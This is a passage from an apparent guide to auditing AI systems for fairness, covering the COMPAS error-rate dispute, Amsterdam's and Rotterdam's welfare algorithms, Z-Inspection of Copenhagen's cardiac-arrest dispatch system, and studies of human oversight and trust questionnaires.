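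COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica counted everyone who scored 5 or higher as higher risk. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. Its error rates cover 7,214 people, and the table shows the rates for the Black and white defendants among them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
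|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| New arrest, among those at higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. The opposite error favoured white defendants, as almost half of those who were arrested again had been given a lower-risk score. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests.

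In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It based its argument on the last row of the table. A higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants, so the score did not exaggerate their risk compared with that of white defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

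Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are linked by an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as higher risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. Northpointe defended equal PPVs, and ProPublica objected to unequal FPRs and FNRs.

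The next table applies the equation to two invented groups of 1,000 people. The score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, but their base rates differ.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
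| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 ≈ 0.17 |

People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score in the first group as in the second, although people with that score reoffend at the same rate in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates that these three rates can all match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

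Any two of the figures can sometimes be made equal for both groups, but this makes another figure worse. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 without changing its PPV would mean missing 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Raising the second group's rate to 0.40 is impossible, because even a score that identified every reoffender would reach only 0.29 at that PPV.

The equation explains much of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, equal to its overall values, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. But Chouldechova found considerable gaps even among people charged only with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of earlier offences, so the gap does not come only from defendants with long records.

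### Choosing which errors to equalise

Calculation cannot determine which of these figures should be equal, because equalising each one protects different people. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and notes that the choice also depends on what follows a high score. A false positive that keeps someone in jail does more harm than one that places them on a support programme.

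For the hiring system, "flagged" means invited to interview. The employer cares about the PPV, because interviewing unsuitable people wastes its time. A qualified woman has more reason to care about the false negative rate, the share of qualified women the system does not invite. An auditor should report both, and ask the employer to state in writing which it chose to equalise and why. The employer could equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but American law forbids employment tests from using different cut-offs by sex or race.

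A longer list of criteria does not remove the need to choose between them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that when base rates differ between groups, any two of these three criteria conflict: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same for each group. It extends such results to finite checklists of any length. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), which summarizes a study published by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concludes that fairness metrics can form part of a legal test for discrimination but cannot prove or prevent discrimination on their own.

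### What the COMPAS data cannot support

After ProPublica published its data, researchers began to use them as a benchmark for showing that new methods make predictions fairer. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), object to this practice, mainly because an arrest is not the same as a crime. Police patrol some places more heavily than others and may arrest a Black person for something they would ignore in a white person. Part of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% may therefore reflect police behaviour, and a method that reproduces the arrest figures more accurately could be reproducing that behaviour.

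The data have other faults. The two-year period includes arrests after the case had closed, although the county used the score for decisions before trial. The cut-off between low and higher risk is arbitrary, and the follow-up periods differed between people with and without a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced this last fault to a mistake in how ProPublica applied its two-year limit, which kept too many reoffenders in the data. The mistake inflated the base rates and the PPVs but had little effect on the false positive rates, which count only people with no new arrest, so it does not overturn ProPublica's central finding.

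Bao and colleagues also point out that a judge decides how to use the score. Some judges ignore the scores, and some studies suggest that judges depart from them more often for Black defendants. ProPublica's table therefore shows errors in the scores, but not how many people spent time in jail because of those errors.

The criticism is strongest against computer scientists who treat the data as an accurate record of crime. It is weaker against ProPublica's original question, which was how a score in daily use treated the people it labelled. If arrests were biased, the score could even have been worse than the figures suggest, because a false alarm that led to an unjustified arrest would count as a correct prediction.

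### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair system for checking welfare applications, then tested it on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the attempt together. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), available from the Pulitzer Center, follows the people involved, while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

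In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an AI system, would take over the first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess.

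The city followed most of the advice in the guidelines. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and limited it to 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out sex, nationality and eventually age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and used the audit framework of the Netherlands Court of Audit. Staff would check every flag, and a different official would make the final decision.

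The training data were weaker than the safeguards. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. The city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgment to decide which cases deserved investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

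#### Four answers to one question

Whether the first model was fair depended on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
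| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's results were worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and worse for all other applicants on the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

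That was a reasonable aim, but a group's false positive share can be low either because the model seldom flags applications that need no investigation or because few people in the group submit such applications. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. This difference is why the gap between the groups is only 4 percentage points on the city's measure but 18 points on the false positive rate. The false positive rate is probably more relevant to a non-Dutch applicant who filled in everything correctly.

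#### Reweighting, and what it moved

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had staff re-examine the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Unusually, the city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, who made more of these mistakes with women and Dutch nationals.

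To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases it was trained on. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. After retraining, the two groups had nearly the same false positive share.

Other gaps widened substantially, including the difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the difference in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other people. Lighthouse Reports says that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The equation rules out equality on all measures at once when base rates differ, but a poor model can sometimes improve on several of them together.

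#### The objections of the Participation Council

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the project to it in late 2021 and removed age and some other variables after its criticism. In March 2022 the council nevertheless asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council was also worried about discrimination and the lack of democratic control.

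Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the reweighting, writing that equal treatment of migrants as a whole did not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. More testing could partly address his objection, although the groups soon become too small to measure. The council's objection would apply even to a model whose mistakes were spread perfectly evenly, so more testing could not resolve it.

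#### The live pilot

The city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center story, it flagged more people than the old procedure and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

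The city gave a more favorable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The data may not be enough to settle the disagreement about performance because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left the city without a comparison from the same months.

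A 22% difference in a pilot of this size can fairly be called "inconclusive". Suppose, for example, that the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men. If it treated the sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. But an inconclusive result was not enough, because the city had promised to prevent discrimination and its project manager could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

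Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which would be expected of a model trained on data in which half the cases deserved investigation. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but would hardly explain the change in who was flagged. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the investigators may have judged them differently.

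In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition on discrimination. Smart Check's managers had wanted about another year of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, though its own tests had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objected that going back was also a decision. He has a point, and the city should also have tried to correct the bias in its caseworkers' decisions. But dropping the model was still defensible, because it had shown no clear advantage that could justify its risks.

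### Rotterdam's welfare score

Rotterdam made far fewer attempts to be fair. Its algorithm ranked current welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, using factors that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The ranking targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It has since abandoned the system.

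van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have found these biases before using the algorithm, by examining its categories and their place in the history of Dutch welfare. An auditor hardly needs two years of outcomes to question a score for clothing. Amsterdam had removed the obvious categories, however, and its model still treated groups differently. Reading the list of variables is a cheap way to catch the worst designs, but the auditor then has to look at results.

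### Harm, cause and justification

Outcome data can show roughly how many people a system burdened. In Amsterdam, applicants who were wrongly flagged could have to hand over bank statements or wait longer for money. The records do not show how much each person suffered. An investigation that found nothing may have been a minor nuisance for one applicant and left another without rent money for several weeks.

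The cause of a gap in outcomes is harder to establish than the gap itself. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank applicants, and its records show that 5% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men got interviews. The system may rank women lower, the recruiter may skip them, or the women may have applied for more popular vacancies. The auditor can compare the rankings with the interview list to separate the first two explanations, and compare women and men within each vacancy to check the third. She can then test the same version of the system with pairs of applications that differ only in the name or a career break, to see whether either affects the rank. If she has the records but no access to the system, she should report the gap without attributing it to a cause.

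A gap with a known cause may be justified, for instance if it comes from requiring a forklift licence for a job that involves driving a forklift. A system may also be unjustified even when there is no gap, as the Participation Council thought Smart Check was. The records can inform that judgement by showing how many errors the system found and how many people it inconvenienced in finding them.

### Monitoring a system in use

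Smart Check passed its tests and failed a few months later, and a hiring system could do the same after an update or a change in who applies. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, therefore propose auditing through continuous statistical monitoring. The auditor turns each requirement into a measurable limit, tracks the system's results as they arrive, and estimates the risk that the system is breaking the limit. As an illustration, they used a monitoring tool to check both ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims about COMPAS, and the verdict depended on which definition of fairness the tool used.

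For the hiring system, the limit might be an impact ratio of at least 0.9. Suppose that in one month 18 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men get interviews. The ratio is 0.9, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6, so the month's figures are compatible with severe discrimination against either sex. After two years at the same rates, with 2,400 women and 2,400 men, the interval is still 0.80 to 1.01. Combining months narrows the interval but hides recent changes. If the provider retrained the model in the final month and women's interview rate fell sharply, the two-year ratio would barely change.

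Monthly checks also produce false alarms, just as testing many traits at once does. At the usual 5% threshold, a perfectly fair system has about a 70% chance of triggering at least one within two years. The auditor needs either a method designed for repeated checks or a stricter monthly threshold, which will take longer to detect a real problem. The acceptable delay depends on how many applicants would lose interviews in the meantime.

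Vadlamani and colleagues present a research agenda and admit that parts of it have no solution yet. Outcome data may arrive late or never. The employer knows its interview rates the same day but may need a year to judge the people it hired. Many requirements also lack an agreed definition that a monitor could apply. Safety, for example, is harder to specify than a selection rate.

When an alarm sounds, there may be no time to retrain the model before the next vacancy closes. The employer could have recruiters read the CVs without the ranking until the provider finds the fault. The employer should measure the recruiters' own selection rates in advance, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, because otherwise it will not know whether switching off the system helps or harms applicants.

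## Interviews, observation and joint assessments with affected people

Selection rates may show that recruiters invite fewer women than men, but not why. A recruiter may distrust career breaks, or she may be so short of time that she stops reading at the tenth name. An auditor can find out by watching her work and asking her about it. Social scientists call such methods qualitative because they produce mainly descriptions and reasons rather than counts.

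These methods can also uncover harms that nobody thought to test for. In Copenhagen, an AI system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop that revealed the system missed more cases when the caller was in a different room from the patient or still driving to them. A fairness test based on sex, age and ethnicity would not have included these callers as a group.

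Interviews can show whose definition of a value a system follows. A recruiter may say a ranking is fair because it applies one rule to everybody, while an applicant may call it unfair because nobody heard her explain a gap in her CV. If the provider measured only the recruiter's kind of fairness, the auditor should say so.

### How a Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection is a process in which experts from several fields examine one AI system together. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes what the developers of Z-Inspection learned from using it on four medical systems and one that monitors heathland by satellite.

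The organisers first check for conflicts of interest, agree how to handle trade secrets, and decide which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. They then assemble a team, ideally of 10 to 20 people. Vetter and colleagues give an example with fifteen: a leader, a minute-taker, two people from the organisation responsible for the system, three specialists in its field, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users. Vetter and colleagues also list affected people among the roles a team needs, but their example does not include that role, so a similar team assessing a hiring system would include a recruiter but no job applicant.

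Next, the team writes scenarios describing who uses the system, what they expect and what might go wrong. One scenario might follow a woman who applies for the warehouse job after five years of caring for her father, and a recruiter who has one afternoon to deal with 400 applications. The organisation has to support its claims about the system with evidence. Vetter and colleagues found that organisations tended to control how a system's effects on people were described, even when they had little experience of its wider effects.

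Small groups of specialists then list the problems they see, in their own words. Many problems are tensions between two values, such as accuracy and fairness. The team calls a tension a true dilemma if it would arise in any system for the same task, a dilemma in practice if it comes from the features of this particular system, and a false dilemma if a known solution would serve both values.

The team then maps each problem to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which gives the specialists a common vocabulary. This was difficult in an assessment of software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, where more than 40 experts listed over 50 problems and different groups assigned similar problems to very different requirements. The team used language-processing software to find overlaps, then agreed on a final list through discussion. Vetter and colleagues see such differences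 as a strength, because each field notices different things. That is reasonable when the aim is to find problems, but a grade based on the number of problems under each requirement would depend heavily on which experts took part.

Finally, the team makes recommendations. It asks the organisation to be open about the trade-off it makes in a true dilemma, often suggests technical changes for a dilemma in practice, and presents the known solution to a false dilemma. The process is voluntary, the experts are unpaid, and the organisation can ignore their advice.

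*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues that such an assessment exposes tensions that a tick-box exercise would hide, and could prepare an organisation for the Act's administrative duties. The process does not examine the law in detail, so some teams have combined it with a rights assessment. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website for public administrations, describes a Dutch pilot that did this for the heathland system. Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, added the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method when they assessed a Korean tool that explains a person's genetic risk of diabetes. They assessed the tool early in its design, when changes are easiest to make.

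### The cardiac arrest system in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. The AI system transcribes the call and alerts the dispatcher if the questions and answers suggest a cardiac arrest. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), the dispatcher must then ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, but may disregard the alert after that.

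Tests of the system had produced mixed results. On 108,607 recorded calls, including 918 cardiac arrests, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers did and was typically faster, taking 44 seconds compared with their 54. But only 21% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers'. In a later randomised trial, the system again detected more arrests than the dispatchers, but showing them its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of arrests. The system was already in use when the trial's results appeared.

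About thirty people took part in the assessment, including doctors, lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and computer scientists. The medical researchers who had commissioned the system took part, but the team excluded the company that built it because of a possible conflict of interest. The experts therefore could not examine the model, though they confirmed the trial's findings from anonymised data. After joint workshops, they split into four groups and then agreed on ten issues and nine tensions.

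The hardest question was whether dispatchers should be allowed to overrule an alert. If the software catches more cardiac arrests than people do, letting dispatchers ignore it could lead to deaths. But fewer than one in five alerts in the trial were correct, so acting on all of them would send ambulances to false alarms while other patients waited. It would also take the decision away from the dispatcher, who is responsible for it. The team did not settle the question. The existing rule of repeating two questions is a sensible compromise because it takes little time and leaves the decision with the dispatcher.

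The experts also debated whether the data were biased. Older men were overrepresented in the calls, but they also have the most cardiac arrests. The evidence was clearer on language, because the system missed more cases when callers spoke no Danish or had a strong dialect. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so relying on the software could make the service worse for callers who speak those languages.

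The team made five preliminary recommendations:

- Help dispatchers understand the alerts, for instance by showing which words triggered them.
- Use more representative training data, or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the training data.
- Involve possible future patients and callers in redesigning the system.
- Study how the dispatcher's questions affect the software's accuracy.
- Ask the authorities whether the system needs certification as a medical device.

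The first recommendation is disputable. Amann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the assessment, cite experiments in which explanations made it harder for users to notice wrong predictions. The third recommendation responds to a gap in the original design, which had involved neither patients nor callers. The designers had reasoned that the patients were clinically dead and that callers never see the alert. But nobody had told callers that software was analysing their calls, which they may care about even if they never see the alert.

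Zicari and colleagues presented these as initial findings and left checking the claims for later, so the assessment did not determine whether the system was trustworthy. It identified several possible reasons why dispatchers seldom acted on alerts, including distrust, too many false alarms and a badly designed alert. Finding out which was right would require further observation and tests.

### What people do when they oversee an algorithm

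In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested human oversight in an experiment on hiring and lending. They first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. They then presented these people in pairs as applicants and asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between them. The professionals were paid more if the applicants they chose did well.

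Some of the professionals decided alone. Others received advice from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected its advice. The professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

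EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The results are consistent with this, although the experiment's task, choosing between strangers who had done sums, is much simpler than real recruitment. Interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment help to explain the behaviour. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

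Records from real recruiters are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look at this list before searching the database themselves, but they skipped it for 21,695 vacancies. The table gives women's selection rate divided by men's.

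| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through searches after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the software would have chosen. Results were most balanced when recruiters looked at the software's list and then did their own search, but this does not show that the list helped. Recruiters chose when to use it, based partly on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

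The recruiters at Jobindex also had more opportunity to correct the software than the professionals in the experiment. They saw about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look for people the software had missed, whereas the professionals could only choose between two applicants. This may explain some of the difference between the studies. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, but the search results hid names, photographs and gender. Interviews could show whether recruiters guessed candidates' gender from other details or judged experience differently from the software.

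### Indicators of oversight for the hiring system

An auditor can combine logs, interviews and observation to find out whether the recruiter really oversees the ranking.

| Question | Indicator | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have enough time? | Minutes per CV opened; number of CVs never opened | Logs; observation on busy and quiet days | An average over all CVs hides the unread ones |
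| Does she overrule the ranking? | Share of the top twenty she replaces; who gains and who loses | The ranking compared with the interview list | An override can add bias as well as remove it |
| Does she have the authority? | Whether she needs approval; what happened after her last override | Separate interviews with her and her manager; emails | She may have permission on paper but face pressure to follow the ranking |
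| Does she have the information? | Share of planted errors she notices | A trial on a copy of the system | She may read more carefully in a trial |

Suppose the recruiter has two hours for 400 CVs, an average of 18 seconds each. The auditor can learn little from that average. If the logs show that she opened only 40, she could spend three minutes on each, but nobody checked the other 360. She may have read carefully and still had no chance of noticing a good applicant in 200th place.

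The Commission's experiment shows why the auditor should record who gains and loses from each override. A recruiter who replaces five of the system's top twenty candidates may have removed five women, even though she looks more independent than a recruiter who replaces none. The experiment also suggests that displaying explanations is weak evidence of oversight, since participants had explanations and a warning but still followed the biased advice.

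An auditor can test more directly whether a recruiter catches the software's errors by planting some. The auditor could place ten well-qualified applicants with career breaks near the bottom of a test ranking and count how many the recruiter selects despite their ranking. If she selects only one, the auditor can ask whether she never saw the others or saw them and agreed with the software. More reading time would help in the first case, and training or different instructions in the second.

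Oversight can also matter to an applicant after the decision. *Better together*, an analysis of human oversight under the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. An auditor could count how many complaints led someone to reread the CV, and ask whether that person could change the decision.

### Who chooses the criteria

Kaya and Bogers chose their fairness measure based on earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives. The measure is meant to compare qualified women with qualified men. But the figures in the table above use everyone with a CV online as the comparison group, whatever their occupation. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, the ratio could fall below 1 even if recruiters treated women and men alike within each occupation.

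In a separate analysis by occupation, which came closer to the intended measure, women were overrepresented in only 13 of 87 job categories. The interviews therefore influenced what the researchers measured, though less than the measure's name suggests. They did not change the software's recommendations during the 27-month study, because Jobindex did not retrain the model.

The European research project FINDHR held group discussions about discrimination in hiring, with and without AI, with 167 people in seven countries. According to WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), the participants faced an increased risk of discrimination because of their personal characteristics. Selecting such people is a good way to find harms, but it cannot show how common those harms are among all applicants. To judge whether the participants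 had any influence, an auditor would need to trace their comments to a change in a criterion or product.

*WeBuildAI* (2019) gave participants more direct control. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with an American charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose who received a donation, based on factors such as distance and poverty. The models' choices then counted as votes on each delivery. A hiring provider could use the same method to let applicants and recruiters weigh experience against qualifications, but someone would still have to decide how many votes each group gets.

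### Audits led by users

Users sometimes start an audit themselves. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews often seemed to show white faces and crop out Black ones, and many people posted images to test this. Twitter had checked the software for bias before launch without finding this problem. After the users' posts, its researchers ran a larger test and found that the software moderately favored white people over Black people and more strongly favored women over men. In 2021 the company largely stopped cropping photos automatically in its phone apps.

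The users had selected themselves and tended to share the most striking examples, so their posts could not show how often the problem occurred. They did identify a harm that the company could then measure. Job applicants would find this much harder, because each sees only her own rejection. They would need a trade union or campaign group to collect their results, or access to a test version of the system.

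Better tools can make such audits more systematic. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training examine software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant rated some comments. A tool then estimated how she would rate many others and showed where the software's scores differed from her estimated ratings. The participants found problems that experts already knew about and some that had received little attention, such as the software's treatment of slurs that minority groups have reclaimed.

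### How researchers check qualitative evidence

Developing interview questions together makes it less likely that one interviewer's habits will shape all the answers. For *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, a study of heart patients' views, the researchers wrote the interview guide together and tried it in a pilot interview. Two of them then conducted the first two Dutch interviews together and adjusted the questions.

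Researchers then code the transcripts for themes, such as pressure to follow the ranking, and check agreement between coders, as they do with documents. They often keep interviewing until new conversations add no themes, a point called saturation. Gaudeul and colleagues used this rule to settle on 13 participants, but it cannot show what people who did not volunteer would have said.

Comparing sources is often the most useful check. A recruiter may say she reads every CV while the logs show she opened only 40. She may also behave differently when an auditor sits beside her, so the auditor should compare that day's logs with those from earlier weeks.

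Researchers can also ask participants to correct a draft. The Copenhagen report, for example, states in one passage that dispatchers helped to design the alert in several workshops, and in another that they had no part in designing the system. The second passage may refer only to the underlying model, and a dispatcher could have clarified this. But participants should not have a veto over the findings, since a manager might want to remove an accurate account of pressure on staff.

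### Objections to qualitative and participatory methods

Qualitative work is slow, and a provider might update its model several times while a team of volunteers is still holding workshops. Findings about the model's output may therefore soon be out of date. Findings about working conditions can last longer, because updating the model will not give the recruiter more time or authority.

Participants are seldom representative, so a few interviews can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. One case is sometimes enough, as when a blind applicant shows that she cannot complete the form. But if ten applicants say the system penalises career breaks, the auditor needs paired tests or employment records to find out whether they are right.

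The objection that another team might reach different conclusions is harder to answer. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that many steps in a Z-Inspection depend on the team's backgrounds and opinions. To measure how much this affects the results, two teams could assess the same system separately and compare their lists of issues. If both found that recruiters had no time to read CVs, it would hardly matter that one team filed this under human oversight and the other under accountability.

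Organisations can also use participation to legitimise a decision they have already taken. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". For example, an employer could sign a contract for the hiring system, ask six applicants only about the colour of the form, and then announce that it had designed the process with job seekers.

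An auditor should compare the dates of the consultation and the contract, and ask who chose the participants, whether they were paid, what they were allowed to change, and whether the employer answered their objections in writing. Consultation can be genuine even if an organisation rejects some of the advice, as Amsterdam did when its council of benefit recipients asked it to stop Smart Check. But if participants could never have changed the criteria or stopped the purchase, the employer should not present their attendance as consent.

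## Surveys and experiments on how people judge trustworthiness

Surveys measure perceived trustworthiness, which is how far people believe a system deserves their trust, whether or not it does. They can show how many applicants distrust a ranking, while a few interviews can show only that some do. These beliefs matter because a recruiter who trusts a ranking too much will stop checking it, and one who trusts it too little will ignore good advice.

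### Building and testing a trust questionnaire

Asking only "Do you trust this system?" is a weak measure of trust, because people understand the question differently and one careless answer determines the whole score. Researchers prefer to use a scale, a set of statements (items) that each person rates, and average the ratings.

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, before most of the systems it is now applied to existed. Seven of its twelve items express trust (for example, "I am confident in the system") and five express distrust. People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers often reword such scales but seldom check whether they still work. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this scale still works when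 "AI" replaces "system".

The team first ran a pilot with 70 people and made minor technical changes. In the main experiment, 1,485 US residents each watched two videos, one of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot described the sky as brown. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

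The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is assumed to reflect one underlying attitude, or factor. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single factor, but this model fitted the new data poorly. It scored 0.887 on an index of fit where 0.95 or more is good, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.952. The two-factor model still fell short on another index, scoring 0.103 when it should be below 0.06. Part of the separation between trust and distrust may also come from the wording, since all the distrust items are negative.

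If the two factors are real, a single average can mislead. An applicant may be confident that the hiring system counts her years of experience correctly and still suspect that the employer will misuse her data. Her average would be the same as that of someone with no opinion.

The next check is internal consistency, the degree to which the items in a group go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to the Krippendorff's alpha that measures agreement between assessors. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is:

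α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The trust items had an alpha of 0.94 and the distrust items 0.88, both high. But alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is only 0.3, seven items give an alpha of 0.75 and eighteen give 0.89, even though the questions are no better. A high alpha also doesn't show that people judge a system correctly, because their answers can be consistent but wrong.

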